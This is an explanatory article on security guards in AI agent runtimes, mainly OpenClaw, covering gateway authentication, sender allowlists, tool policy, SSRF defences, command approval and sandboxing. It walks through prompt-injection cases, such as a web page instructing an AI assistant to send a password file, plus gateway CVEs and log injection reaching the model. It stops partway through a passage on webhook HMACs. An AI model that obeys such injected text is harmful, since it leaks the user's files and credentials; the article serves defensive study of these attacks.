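# Security-critical components of AI agent runtimes: command approval, gateway authentication, SSRF protection and tool policy

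## What an agent runtime does and what its guards must guarantee

An agent runtime is a program that passes input to a language model and carries out the actions requested in the model's output. A language model by itself only produces text. The runtime gives it a list of tools, such as fetching a web page or running a shell command, and the model can respond with a tool call, a structured request to run one named tool with given arguments. The runtime runs the tool, returns the result to the model and repeats this until the model writes a final reply. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are runtimes that programmers use from a terminal. Developers can also build such a loop into their own software. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a kit that embeds Claude Code's loop in other applications and lets the developer control its tools and permissions.

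OpenClaw is an open-source runtime that users can reach through chat apps such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and was renamed OpenClaw in January 2026. Its central component is the gateway, a long-running server that authenticates connections and routes messages, tool calls and approvals. The gateway can run commands on its own machine and on nodes, which are other machines or apps that the owner has paired with it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 OpenClaw security advisories (published notices of a vulnerability) from eleven weeks of early 2026.

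The model's output determines much of what happens in an agent runtime, unlike in a conventional application, because a tool call can start a command, overwrite a file or send a message. The runtime therefore needs guards, which are components that decide whether to allow a given action.

The runtime itself affects how often attacks on an agent succeed. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attack cases against OpenClaw and five related products. With the same model, Kimi-K2.5, attempts to spread from one machine to another succeeded 8.33% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% on KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's hosted service. Those percentages are consistent with one and eight successes in twelve cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is hard to attribute the gap to the model.

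### From a chat message to a test run

Suppose a developer makes a harmless request, asking her OpenClaw assistant on Telegram to read a linked page of setup notes and then run her project's tests. Six checks happen between her message and the reply.

The gateway first controls who may connect to it. Command-line tools, control panels and nodes communicate with it over a network connection, and each must present a token, password or other proof of identity. In an ordinary installation, the gateway listens only on loopback, the address a machine uses to reach itself, so other machines cannot connect directly. In container images, it listens on other addresses too, and OpenClaw's *Security* recommends authentication for these images.

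The developer's message arrives through Telegram's servers, not over such a connection from her phone, and the gateway has to establish who sent it. An adapter, the part of OpenClaw that handles one chat platform, checks for the sender on an allowlist, a list of permitted senders. Most channels answer an unknown sender's direct message with a pairing code and don't process the message until the owner approves the sender. In groups, OpenClaw usually also waits until someone mentions the bot.

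As OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes, the runtime then picks the session, loads the installed skills (downloadable extensions), assembles the prompt and calls the model. The model's first tool call is a request to fetch the linked page. Tool policy decides whether this agent may use the fetch tool in this session. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, a denial always overrides a permission, and a non-empty allowlist blocks every tool it omits. The runtime also checks the arguments against the tool's declared format. Plugins can inspect the call too, and if one blocks it, no other plugin can lift the block.

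The gateway's machine sends the request for the page, and it may be able to reach internal servers that an outsider cannot. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a program send a request to a destination the requester could not or should not reach. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* lists two defences against SSRF: blocking forbidden IP addresses, and DNS pinning, which makes the runtime connect to the same address it looked up and checked. When the page's text comes back, OpenClaw puts it between markers with a random boundary and adds a security notice to help the model tell the page from the developer's words.

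The model's second tool call contains the test command. Tool policy applies again, but it only determines whether the agent may run shell commands at all. Command approval then checks the specific command. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs on a real machine only when the policy, the allowlist and, where the policy requires one, the user's answer all allow it. However, the default settings on the gateway's machine and on nodes require no allowlist match and prompt for nothing, so the developer may never be asked. She has to choose the stricter "ask" mode to get a prompt for commands outside her allowlist.

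The sandbox, an operating-system or container boundary around a running process, determines what the command can touch. OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about the default. The architecture diagram in the threat model labels the Docker sandbox "default", while OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes sandboxing as opt-in, with commands running on the gateway's machine when it is off. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` prints what a given installation does, which is more reliable than either page. The tests run, the model reads their output, and the gateway sends a summary to Telegram.

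### Why the runtime must not trust the model

The developer's request shows where an attack would enter, even though nobody attacked her. She didn't choose the text on the linked page or the exact command the model wrote after reading it.

Prompt injection happens when a model treats text in the content it reads as an instruction and follows it. Suppose the page of setup notes includes a sentence telling any AI assistant to send the project's password file to the page's author. A human reader would ignore it, but a model may produce a tool call that attaches the file to a message. This call has the same form as any other. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the policy engine has no information about the intent behind the call. MITRE (2026), the American research organisation, also concluded from its own investigation of OpenClaw that untrusted content can induce tool calls that nobody approved.

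Newer models resist prompt injection better. OpenClaw cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios, in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which appears to report the same contest, counts more than 8,000 successes across 13 models. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who can make 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenClaw also cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences when human attackers adapt to them.

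A low failure rate is useful, but it does not authorize a model's actions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, assume that models are unreliable rather than malicious, and treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision. Jin and Jiao (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime with the same separation, in which the model proposes actions and the host program authorizes them, though they claim no formal safety guarantee for it. OpenClaw applies the idea in a small way by not executing a complete tool call that a model prints as ordinary text. The model has to issue the call again through the proper interface.

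### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker's powers depend on how he reaches the runtime. Five positions matter for the guards in OpenClaw and programs like it.

- A stranger on the network can try to connect to the gateway. Loopback listening keeps him out until someone exposes the port, and after that only authentication does.
- A web page open in the user's browser has a shorter route. The browser often runs on the same machine as the gateway, so a script on the page can try the loopback address. The gateway therefore has to check the request's origin: the scheme, host and port of the page that started it.
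- A stranger in a chat channel can send messages and choose his own display name. He meets the sender check first.
- The author of content the model reads needs no connection and no account. A web page, an email, an attachment or a pasted log will carry his text to the model, even when only the owner can message the bot.
- The author of an installed skill starts from inside. A skill includes a file of instructions that OpenClaw loads into the model's context, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that the runtime gives those instructions the same trust as the operator's own.

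The operator is the person or client with authority to configure and command the runtime, so a skill author with that level of trust has few protections left to bypass. OpenClaw, by its own account, has no sandbox separating an installed skill from the agent's privileges. Surapani and colleagues add other attacker positions, including a compromised sub-agent and an insider who issues overly broad credentials.

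### What each guard must guarantee

"Secure" is not something anyone can test. The table states one narrower promise for each guard, with a trial that could prove it false.

| Guard | Guarantee | A trial that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway authentication | No function that reads data or changes anything answers a connection that has not proved its identity. | Call each function without credentials, from another machine and from a web page on the same machine. |
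| Sender check | No message from an unapproved sender starts a run of the agent. | Write from a new account that shares only a display name with an approved one. |
| Operator permissions | A connection can perform only the operations that its scopes (named sets of operations) include. | Connect with the narrowest scope and call everything outside it. |
| Tool policy | No tool runs in a session whose policy denies it, whichever route the call takes. | Deny one tool, then request it through the model, a plugin and a sub-agent. |
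| SSRF protection | The runtime opens no connection to an address it has not checked, including after a redirect. | Fetch a name that leads to an internal test server, first directly and then through a redirect. |
| Command approval | No command runs that differs from the one the operator approved. | Approve a script, edit it before it starts, and see whether the run stops. |
| Approval prompts | A request that nobody answers does not run. | Close every approval screen and wait for the prompt to expire. |
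| Sandbox | No process inside can reach a file or network that the configuration leaves out. | Try one of each from inside. |

OpenClaw rates five source files as critical. Four of them implement command approval, gateway authentication, SSRF protection and the sandbox's tool policy. The fifth wraps external content in markers before the model reads it. Its guarantee is weaker because a tester can confirm that every fetched page arrives inside the markers, but not that the model will ignore instructions in the page.

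### The principles behind the guarantees

Several rows of the table depend on complete mediation, the rule that every access must pass through the check. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) traces its guard for agent actions to James Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor: the monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. These principles are old, and the paper claims no novelty for them. They are hard to meet, as *Governed MCP* (2026) illustrates. An initial claim of full mediation over 123 paths in Anima OS, an experimental operating system for agents, was withdrawn after a recount found 59 paths from agent to system, of which 43 passed a check. A narrower claim, that mediation is complete for two named groups of functions, still held after the recount. A vendor who promises complete mediation should be able to list every path from agent to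 system and show which ones are checked.

The test run also raises the problem of where to put the check. The runtime receives one command, but the test suite it starts may open hundreds of files or connect to the internet. *Kairos* (2026) objects that monitors at the tool-call level cover only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor sits lower, on the host, where all input and output must pass. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, and can block one harmful request while the rest of the tool run continues. *Metis* (2026) stays at the tool-call level and adds that a runtime must decide whether to allow a call before it has any effect, whichever route the call arrives by.

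A check at a lower level observes more actions but has less information about their purpose. Reading a password file could be part of a test or a theft, and the system call is the same in both cases. *AgentBouncer* sends requests that its preset profile does not cover to a second language model, which judges whether the access is necessary and safe. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* uses no model in the decision. The second approach fits the table better because a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input and an auditor can replay it, but it is also blunter. *Kairos* argues that a monitor limited to yes or no must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through, and it proposes holding effects back until the monitor can validate them.

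Least privilege limits the damage a mistake can do by giving each part only the authority its task needs. The developer's request needs a fetch tool and a way to run tests, but not the ability to send email. Tool lists alone restrict authority less than they appear to. OpenClaw warns that its tool policy filters by name and does not inspect what a shell command does, so an operator who denies the file-writing tools but permits the shell has not made the agent read-only. For risky pages, it is better to have a separate reader agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, pass a summary to the main agent. The summary can still carry an injected instruction, but the agent that read the hostile page had little authority to misuse.

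The password-file example is also a confused-deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a program, the deputy, to use authority it holds on someone else's behalf for the attacker's purposes. The page's author cannot read the developer's files himself, so he uses her assistant's access to them. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a failure of this type, and so ask whether the right person authorized this particular action. Checking that the agent holds a valid credential does not answer that question, because the credential is always valid in a confused-deputy attack. In SSRF, the attacker similarly uses the authority that the runtime has from its position on the network.

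A guard must also fail closed, meaning that it refuses a request when it cannot complete a check. If an approval prompt cannot be displayed or times out, OpenClaw denies the command unless the operator has configured it otherwise. It also denies the command if the database that holds the approval policy is unavailable. Both rules annoy people whose harmless jobs stop overnight, which is presumably why operators can relax the first.

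A guard's check can become outdated if what it examined changes before the program uses it. For example, someone may edit a script after the operator has approved it, or a host name may start pointing to a different address. DNS pinning solves this problem for network requests. For commands on a node, OpenClaw ties the approval to the exact arguments, the working folder and, where applicable, the path of the program. It checks the program again before launch and stops the run if the file has changed. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to the script file, and refuses to create the approval if it cannot identify exactly one. OpenClaw calls this binding best-effort. A test suite, for example, loads many files, and the approval covers at most one of them.

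*Agenra* (2026) addresses a related problem. It marks an approval as used before the tool runs, so the agent cannot use it again. Its monitor can confirm that an approval exists, but it cannot prove that the reviewer judged correctly, and no other design for command approval can either.

### One trusted operator per gateway

All these guarantees depend on who is being protected from whom. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway. A trust boundary is a line across which a program must check requests because the two sides have different authority. Everyone with access to the gateway is inside the boundary, and they are either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another.

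An authenticated operator is trusted to use the control plane, the functions that change configuration, permissions and approvals. Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration files also counts as a trusted operator. Anyone allowed to message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, so a colleague who joined the chat to ask about schedules can also ask the agent to run commands. By default, an agent with tools and no sandbox can read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. The session key selects a conversation but is not proof of who is using it.

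OpenClaw offers some controls within a gateway, but they have limits. Named operator roles restrict what each teammate's connection can do, but the documentation describes them as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". Command approvals reduce accidents and express what the operator intended, but they do not separate one user from another, and an approved command can change any file that the machine or sandbox lets it change. The strongest of these controls is a role that requires a sandbox. Its holder cannot use the usual override to escape the sandbox, and execution stops if the sandbox is unavailable. Even this role works within a gateway whose users are supposed to trust one another.

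The model is reasonable for one person running an assistant on her own computer. She is the only user and already has full authority over the machine, so barriers between users would protect nothing. The model is a poor fit for a company that puts one tool-enabled agent in a channel full of contractors and customers. Users who may be hostile to one another need separate gateways, and preferably separate operating-system accounts or machines. The project also uses the model to decide which reports to accept as vulnerabilities, and a flaw that matters only between hostile users of one gateway does not qualify.

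People who write web pages and emails are not users of the gateway, yet their text reaches an agent that holds the operator's authority. OpenClaw's stated order of defence is identity, scope, then model: decide who can talk to the bot, then where it can act, and assume that someone will manipulate the model anyway. Identity checks don't protect against a malicious page that the owner asked the agent to read, so the defence there depends on scope. If the operator keeps the default settings and lets the agent run commands, there is neither an approval prompt nor a sandbox between that page and the shell.

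## Authenticating connections to the gateway

The gateway must establish who is connecting before it acts on a request, because an operator's connection gives access to the control plane. Clients connect over a WebSocket, which starts as an ordinary web request and then stays open so that both sides can send messages. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* describes the messages that the client and gateway exchange.

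### From the first request to an open session

The gateway's listening address determines who can send it requests. The gateway uses port 18789, and OpenClaw's *Network exposure* recommends opening it beyond loopback only with authentication and a firewall. A firewall rule for the host's incoming traffic may not block traffic to a published Docker container port, because that traffic passes through Docker's own forwarding rules.

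The gateway then compares the connection's Origin header with the origins it accepts. When a web page starts a connection, the browser adds this header, and the page's script cannot change it. An operator who exposes the Control UI, OpenClaw's browser panel, beyond loopback normally has to list the permitted origins. A wildcard in that list allows every website. Another setting, which OpenClaw labels dangerous, takes the permitted origin from the request's Host header. An attacker can defeat this check through DNS rebinding, which means pointing his own domain name to the gateway's address so that both headers contain his domain. Even a strict origin check restricts only browsers, because other programs can send any Origin header.

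The gateway limits the resources that clients can use before they authenticate. OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* gives a default limit of 128 unfinished connections per client address, and the protocol caps each message sent before authentication at 64 KiB.

Once the connection is open, the gateway sends a challenge that contains a nonce, a random value used only once. The client must answer with a connect request that contains its role (operator or node), the scopes it wants, and usually a shared token or password. The gateway must not grant those scopes without checking them. The request also contains a device identity, which consists of a public key, an identifier derived from that key, and a signature that covers the nonce and other details of the request. The private key stays on the device. Someone who recorded a handshake cannot reuse its signature, because the next challenge has a different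 nonce. The gateway also rejects a signature that is too old or an identifier that does not match the key.

The gateway compares the token or password it receives with its own copy. An ordinary text comparison stops at the first character that differs, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. With enough precise measurements, an attacker could recover the secret one character at a time. A constant-time comparison prevents this by taking the same time wherever the mismatch occurs. Network delays make the timing difference hard to measure, and attempt limits slow the attacker down, but a constant-time comparison is still worth using because it adds almost no processing time. An auditor can check for it by reading the function that compares the secrets.

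By default, OpenClaw refuses connections from an address for five minutes after ten failed attempts from it within 60 seconds. A wrong credential counts as a failed attempt, but a missing one does not. The gateway counts failures for shared secrets and device tokens separately, so a successful login with a device token does not reset the count of failed password guesses.

A new device also needs pairing, a one-time approval that makes it trusted. The owner normally approves the device, but the gateway automatically approves one that connects directly over loopback. A connection through the local or private network needs the owner's approval even if it starts on the gateway's own machine. Operators can let OpenClaw automatically pair new nodes in a chosen address range. This option is off by default and does not apply to operator or browser clients.

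Before version 2026.2.2, the gateway skipped the device identity check if a request contained a token, without first validating that token. NVD's *CVE-2026-28472 Detail* (2026) states that an attacker could connect without a device identity or pairing and potentially gain operator access.

If every check succeeds, the gateway replies with a message that opens the session and lists its role and scopes. For a paired device, the reply can include a device token, which the client stores and presents the next time it connects. OpenClaw ties each token to one device and role, so the owner of a lost phone can revoke its token without changing the secret on every other device. Replacing a token cannot give the device a role that its pairing did not grant. Without administrator scope, a paired device can replace or revoke only its own tokens.

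### Tokens, passwords, proxies and private networks

OpenClaw supports several ways to prove identity in the connect request. They differ mainly in which conditions outside the gateway must hold for the check to be reliable.

| Method | What the gateway checks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared token | The client knows a long random string. | Nobody else has obtained the string. |
| Password | The client knows a secret, often one that a person chose. | Nobody else has obtained the secret or can guess it. |
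| Trusted reverse proxy | The request comes from a listed proxy and has a header naming the user. | The proxy authenticates every user, replaces any such header the client sent, and is the only route to the gateway. |
| Private-network identity header | The network's local service confirms that the sender's address belongs to the named user. | No hostile program runs on the gateway's machine. |

A token is the usual choice, and OpenClaw's setup generates one even when the gateway listens only on loopback. The gateway won't start if the secret is blank, the word "undefined" or "null", or a placeholder from a published example. OpenClaw's audit command warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters. Length is only a rough guide to strength, because a song lyric can be longer than that and still be in an attacker's dictionary. OpenClaw suggests generating the secret with a command that produces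 256 random bits.

If a token or password leaks, the gateway cannot distinguish the thief from the owner by the secret alone. A leak is especially serious on the gateway's HTTP interface, where a caller with the shared secret receives the full default set of operator scopes, even if it requests fewer in a header. Giving the secret to a script that only needs read access is therefore unwise. Unlike a device's private key, which is never sent, the secret is also included in the request, so anyone on the route can read it if the connection is unencrypted.

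A reverse proxy is a server that receives connections on behalf of another server and forwards them. A company might use one to make employees sign in with their work accounts. The proxy then adds a header such as `x-forwarded-user` with the employee's name. A client that can reach the gateway without going through the proxy can send the same header. OpenClaw therefore accepts the header only from listed proxy addresses and, by default, refuses it from loopback, where any local program could supply it. The proxy must also overwrite the forwarding headers it receives, because appending to them would keep the values the client sent.

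Proxy authentication moves much of the decision about who may connect from the runtime to the proxy. A Control UI session can then connect without a device identity, so pairing no longer controls access to the Control UI. If the operator leaves the list of permitted users empty, the gateway admits everyone whom the proxy authenticates, which in a large company may be the entire staff. OpenClaw's audit raises a critical finding whenever this mode is on, even if it is configured correctly, as a reminder that security now depends on the proxy. OpenClaw also rejects a configuration that combines this mode with a shared token, because a loopback request could silently authenticate by the wrong method.

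Tailscale joins a person's or company's devices into a private network. Its Serve feature can forward requests from that network to the gateway, with a header naming the user. According to OpenClaw's *Tailscale*, the gateway checks this name before accepting it. It looks up the owner of the sender's address through the Tailscale service on its own machine and compares the result with the header.

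The gateway must also verify that the request came through Tailscale. According to the documentation for OpenClaw 2026.6.9, that version checked for a loopback source and three forwarding headers, all of which a local program could imitate. The current design uses a separate listener for Tailscale traffic and does not accept these headers as proof of identity on the ordinary port. The new listener is still on loopback, which is presumably why OpenClaw still assumes that the machine is trustworthy. OpenClaw recommends requiring a token or password if untrusted code may run on the machine.

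Tailscale identity authenticates the Control UI's connection but does not replace device identity, and nodes still need ordinary pairing. Most HTTP endpoints do not accept Tailscale identity. Tailscale's Funnel feature exposes a service to the public internet, so OpenClaw will not start in Funnel mode without password authentication.

These arrangements are often more than a single user needs for remote access. OpenClaw recommends the narrowest exposure that works, such as keeping the gateway on loopback and connecting to it through an SSH tunnel, which encrypts traffic and authenticates the user before forwarding any of it.

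### Why a loopback connection does not identify its caller

Early versions of OpenClaw treated loopback connections as if they came from the machine's owner, and both of the best-known gateway flaws of 2026 depended on that trust.

A local address doesn't prove that the owner opened the connection, mainly because the browser runs strangers' scripts on the owner's machine. For ordinary web requests, the same-origin policy largely prevents a page on one site from reading another site's replies. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) points out that browsers don't apply this policy to WebSockets and leave the server to check the Origin header. A page could therefore open a WebSocket to the gateway on localhost, and the connection would have a local address. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the user would see nothing.

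A reverse proxy on the gateway's machine causes a similar confusion, because every request it forwards arrives from loopback, wherever it came from. OpenClaw looks for forwarding headers and, on authenticated routes, refuses requests that carry them if the operator has not listed the proxy. A simple TCP forwarder adds no headers, so OpenClaw cannot distinguish its traffic from a local program's. A better address check would not help, because the address really is local. OpenClaw warns operators not to use such a forwarder as a security boundary.

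### CVE-2026-25253: the token sent to a stranger's server

The first of the two flaws was in the Control UI, which accepted a gateway address from a parameter in its URL, saved it and immediately connected to it. The connect request included the user's stored token, so if a user followed a link containing the address of an attacker's server, the Control UI sent the token to that server.

The operator had entered the token for one gateway, but the panel would send it to any server address it was given. Anyone could supply that address by writing a link, whether or not they were entitled to choose where the token went.

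An attacker could steal and use the token even when the gateway was kept on loopback. The theft worked because the user's browser made the outgoing connection. depthfirst found that the gateway did not check the origin of incoming WebSockets, so the attacker's page could connect to the local gateway through the same browser and present the stolen token. The token carried enough authority for the attacker to go on to execute commands.

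OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which The Hacker News (2026) dates to January 30, 2026. According to depthfirst, the patch adds a confirmation prompt before the Control UI connects to a new gateway address. Users who suspected a leak also had to replace their tokens, since updating does not invalidate a stolen token.

The confirmation prompt prevents silent connections, but it relies on the user to recognise a wrong address. A stronger rule would tie each stored credential to the gateway that issued it. OpenClaw's reference client now does something similar in one situation. If a shared token fails, the client will retry with a stored device token only over loopback or over an encrypted connection whose certificate the user has pinned.

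### ClawJacked: a password guessed through the browser

The flaw that Oasis Security named ClawJacked did not involve a stolen token. Some accounts identify it as CVE-2026-25253, but the matching advisory is CVE-2026-32025, and OpenClaw fixed the two flaws four weeks apart.

In the ClawJacked scenario, a developer protects a loopback gateway with a password and then visits a malicious page. A script on the page opens a WebSocket to the gateway and repeatedly guesses the password. The gateway did not count or log failed guesses from localhost. After a correct guess, it paired the script as a trusted device without asking the developer. Oasis Security demonstrated the whole sequence from an unrelated website.

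The change that added limits on authentication attempts to OpenClaw exempted loopback connections so that a user's own command-line sessions could never lock her out. It also created the limiter only for operators who configured it, so an exposed gateway without that setting had no limit on remote guesses either. Automatic pairing was also a convenience, and both it and the loopback exemption relied on the assumption that a local connection came from a program the owner had chosen to run.

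GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) calls ClawJacked "serious, but conditional", because the gateway had to use a password and the attacker had to guess it. Guessing posed no practical risk to a gateway with a long random token. Oasis Security's description of OpenClaw as having been "trivially vulnerable" to takeover from any website is therefore too broad, though its alarm was justified for people who had chosen an ordinary password. ClawJacked has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, lower than the 8.8 that GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the token leak, and the only difference between their scoring vectors is ClawJacked's higher attack complexity.

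The fix came in version 2026.2.25, which The Hacker News (2026) dates to February 26. OSV's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) says that browser clients could bypass both the origin checks and the attempt limit on loopback. This suggests that the January repair fixed only part of the origin problem. In current versions, a connection with a browser's Origin header never receives the loopback exemption. The gateway counts failed attempts from these connections separately for each page origin, so a malicious site uses up its own allowance without locking out the owner's command-line tools.

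OpenClaw's documentation still describes automatic pairing for direct loopback connections. To check whether a web page can use automatic pairing, an operator should try connecting to the installed version from a page on an unlisted origin, with the correct password. The gateway should refuse the connection before pairing begins.

### What an attempt limit changes

Oasis Security measured "hundreds" of guesses a second from a browser. The table below illustrates how long it would take to try every candidate at an assumed 300 guesses a second, for a list of 10,000 common passwords and for a random 128-bit token, which has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible values. On average, a successful search takes half as long.

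| Guessing rate | 10,000 passwords | Random 128-bit token |
|---|---|---|
| 300 a second, no limit | 33 seconds | 3.6 × 10^28 years |
| Nine a minute | 18.5 hours | 7 × 10^31 years |
| Ten every five minutes | 3.5 days | 3 × 10^32 years |

The bottom row closely matches OpenClaw's documented default for an attacker who makes ten attempts almost at once and then waits out the five-minute lockout. The middle row is for an attacker who stays just below ten failures a minute and never triggers the lockout, so a limit of "ten attempts, then five minutes" is weaker than it first appears.

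Even at the weaker figure, the limit means that the victim of a browser attack has to leave the malicious page open for most of a day instead of half a minute, and the attack fails anyway if the password isn't on the list. An attacker who can reach an exposed gateway directly doesn't need a victim's browser and can divide the list among several addresses, each with its own allowance. OpenClaw keeps its counters in memory, so replacing the gateway process also clears them.

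By default, OpenClaw never locks out local programs other than browsers, but it delays its reply to them after repeated failures. The project acknowledges that the delay does not protect against a program that can open many connections at once, because the gateway compares the credential before the delay begins.

The token column shows that a random secret protects the gateway better than any limit on guesses. An attacker can't feasibly guess a random 128-bit token even without a limit, and a good limit only delays the guessing of a common password. The limit is still useful because an operator may choose a weak secret, and because the owner can see from a burst of refusals in the log that someone is guessing.

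### Listeners beside the gateway

These checks protect the gateway's own port, but an agent runtime often opens other ports, and each needs its own authentication. In OpenClaw, the bridge that controls the sandbox's browser and the remote-desktop access to that browser both once lacked the gateway's authentication, so anyone who could reach one of these listeners could bypass the gateway's token, origin check and pairing. The danger depended on where the listener could be reached from and what the browser was doing. For example, anyone who controls a browser that is signed in to an email account can access the email.

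Such gaps arise easily when a developer adds a helper service and relies on loopback or a container's network to keep out everything except the runtime. A web page open in a local browser can send requests to a loopback service, and a published container port can expose a service outside the container's network. The remedy is to require a credential on every listener, including internal ones, and to close any that the current task does not need. An operator can look for forgotten listeners by starting the sandbox, browser and remote-desktop features, listing every port the machine is listening on, and trying each without a credential.

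On the gateway's main port, OpenClaw answers basic health checks without authentication, and some webhook routes rely on their own signatures. The port also serves small web pages that the agent writes. OpenClaw advises treating these pages as untrusted content and not serving them from the same origin as any privileged panel. If the operator selects the full mode of local discovery, the gateway announces its installation path to the local network, and the path can include the owner's username. The default mode omits the path.

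### What counts of exposed gateways measure

Security companies scan the internet for OpenClaw gateways, and The Hacker News cites reports by Bitsight and NeuralTrust on the risks of instances that their owners left connected to the internet. A scanner tries many addresses and counts the replies that look like OpenClaw. A high count is good evidence that people are moving the gateway off loopback, whether deliberately or through a container's default settings.

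The number of gateways found by a scan is weak evidence of how many an attacker could take over. A gateway can answer a health check and still require a strong token for everything else, so the total would include it along with gateways that have no authentication. The total may also include decoys run by researchers, and it may count an installation twice if its address changes. A scanner that tries only port 18789 will miss gateways on other ports and may miss those behind a proxy. Finding out which gateways accept connections from strangers would mean trying to connect to other people's machines as an operator, which a careful researcher would not do without permission.

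The count also excludes gateways that listen only on loopback. CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked both affected such gateways, so the number at risk from a malicious page could have been much larger than any scan would find. The version number and credential type are better indicators of that risk, but an external scan cannot obtain either from a loopback gateway.

Attackers can exploit a publicly accessible gateway without a full login. Before OpenClaw version 2026.2.13, they could send WebSocket requests to such a gateway and write text of their choice into its logs. The agent sometimes reads those logs when troubleshooting, so the text could reach the model as a prompt injection. According to Eye Security, quoted in The Hacker News, this could influence the agent's troubleshooting or lead it to disclose data, but would not produce an "instant takeover".

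## Checking message senders, webhooks and operator permissions

The gateway uses a valid credential to identify the client that opened a connection. Separate checks must establish who wrote a message that arrives through a chat platform, whether the platform really delivered it, and which operations an authenticated client may perform. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted, 119 concern the channel adapters, which check senders and deliveries, and 121 concern the gateway.

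### Names that a user can change

An adapter checks each message's sender against the operator's allowlist, and the result depends on which field it compares. Chat platforms usually supply both a permanent identifier that they assign to the account and a readable name that the user can change.

Nextcloud Talk, the chat service of a self-hosted office suite, puts a user's identifier in `actor.id` and the display name in `actor.name`. OpenClaw's optional plugin for it accepted a match on either. If an operator allowed the user whose identifier was `alice`, any other user on that server could pass the check by changing their display name to "alice". OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists plugin version 2026.2.6 as the fix. The patch stopped passing the display name to the matching function. It also removed "name" from the match types the function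 can report, so any other code that still relied on a name match would cause a type error.

Telegram gives every account a permanent number, and users can also register a username. If someone gives up a username, another person can claim it. An operator who had allowed `@alice` could therefore admit a stranger without changing the configuration. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28480 Detail*, OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.14 accepted usernames. Current versions match only the number.

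Developers deliberately added name matching to both adapters as a convenience, so the passing tests showed only that the code worked as they intended. The Telegram patch kept one of those tests but reversed its expected result. The test used to require that a group message from a listed username start the agent, and it now requires that such a message not start it.

Dropping usernames would have locked out people whom operators had properly listed, so OpenClaw extended its repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to look up each listed username's numeric ID on Telegram and write it into the configuration. The security company Positive Technologies describes the conversion as best-effort in *PT-2026-22442* and says it requires the bot's token. OpenClaw's audit command warns about any usernames that remain.

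The conversion finds only whoever holds the username on the day it runs. If the username now belongs to someone else, the conversion permanently adds that new holder to the list. An operator with old entries should check each converted number against one the person supplies.

### Why separate adapters repeated the mistake

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 13 of the 35 channel advisories in their February snapshot to changeable identity fields. The affected adapters include those for Google Chat, Feishu, Discord and Matrix. Developers wrote each adapter separately, following its platform's conventions, and OpenClaw had no shared function for identifying senders. Operators would also rather type a readable name into a configuration file, which probably made it attractive to rely on names in each adapter.

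The paper argues that one shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. That is probably too strong, because a shared function cannot determine which field a given platform keeps fixed, so each adapter's author would still have to choose it. But the function would make that choice explicit, and a reviewer could check 15 such choices much faster than 15 separate matching routines.

The count of 13 may also be slightly too high. It includes an iMessage advisory, but the iMessage flaw that GitLab describes had a different cause: senders approved for direct messages also passed the check for groups.

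### What a sender's approval covers

That iMessage flaw shows that an adapter can identify a sender correctly and still give them too much access. According to OpenClaw's *Telegram access control*, pairing now gives a Telegram user access to direct messages only. Operators who restrict group senders must list the allowed senders in the configuration. OpenClaw has treated this separation between direct-message and group access as a security boundary since version 2026.2.25.

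Another list determines who can use owner-only commands. If that list is empty, the first person the operator approves for direct messages also becomes the owner, with authority over command approvals. An operator who tests a new bot by approving a friend's account first would therefore make that friend the owner. According to OSV's *GHSA-39mp-545q-w789* (2026), before version 2026.3.24 an approved sender who was not the owner could change an owner-only setting for message delivery.

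An empty list also needs a defined meaning. The documentation for the optional Twitch adapter described its list of user IDs as a strict allowlist, but if the operator had set no permitted roles, the adapter admitted any Twitch user who mentioned the bot. For Telegram, OpenClaw now rejects a configuration that selects the allowlist policy for direct messages but lists nobody.

### Checking that the platform sent the webhook

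An adapter can request new messages from the platform, or the platform can deliver them to a webhook, a web address where the gateway receives requests. OpenClaw uses a webhook for Telegram only if the operator configures one. Anyone who can reach a webhook can send it a request, and the request's body identifies the sender. A forged Telegram request can therefore contain the owner's permanent number and pass even the strictest allowlist.

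Many platforms prevent such forgeries with an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from a message and a secret key it shares with the receiver. For a key K, a message m and a hash function H such as SHA-256, the definition is:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

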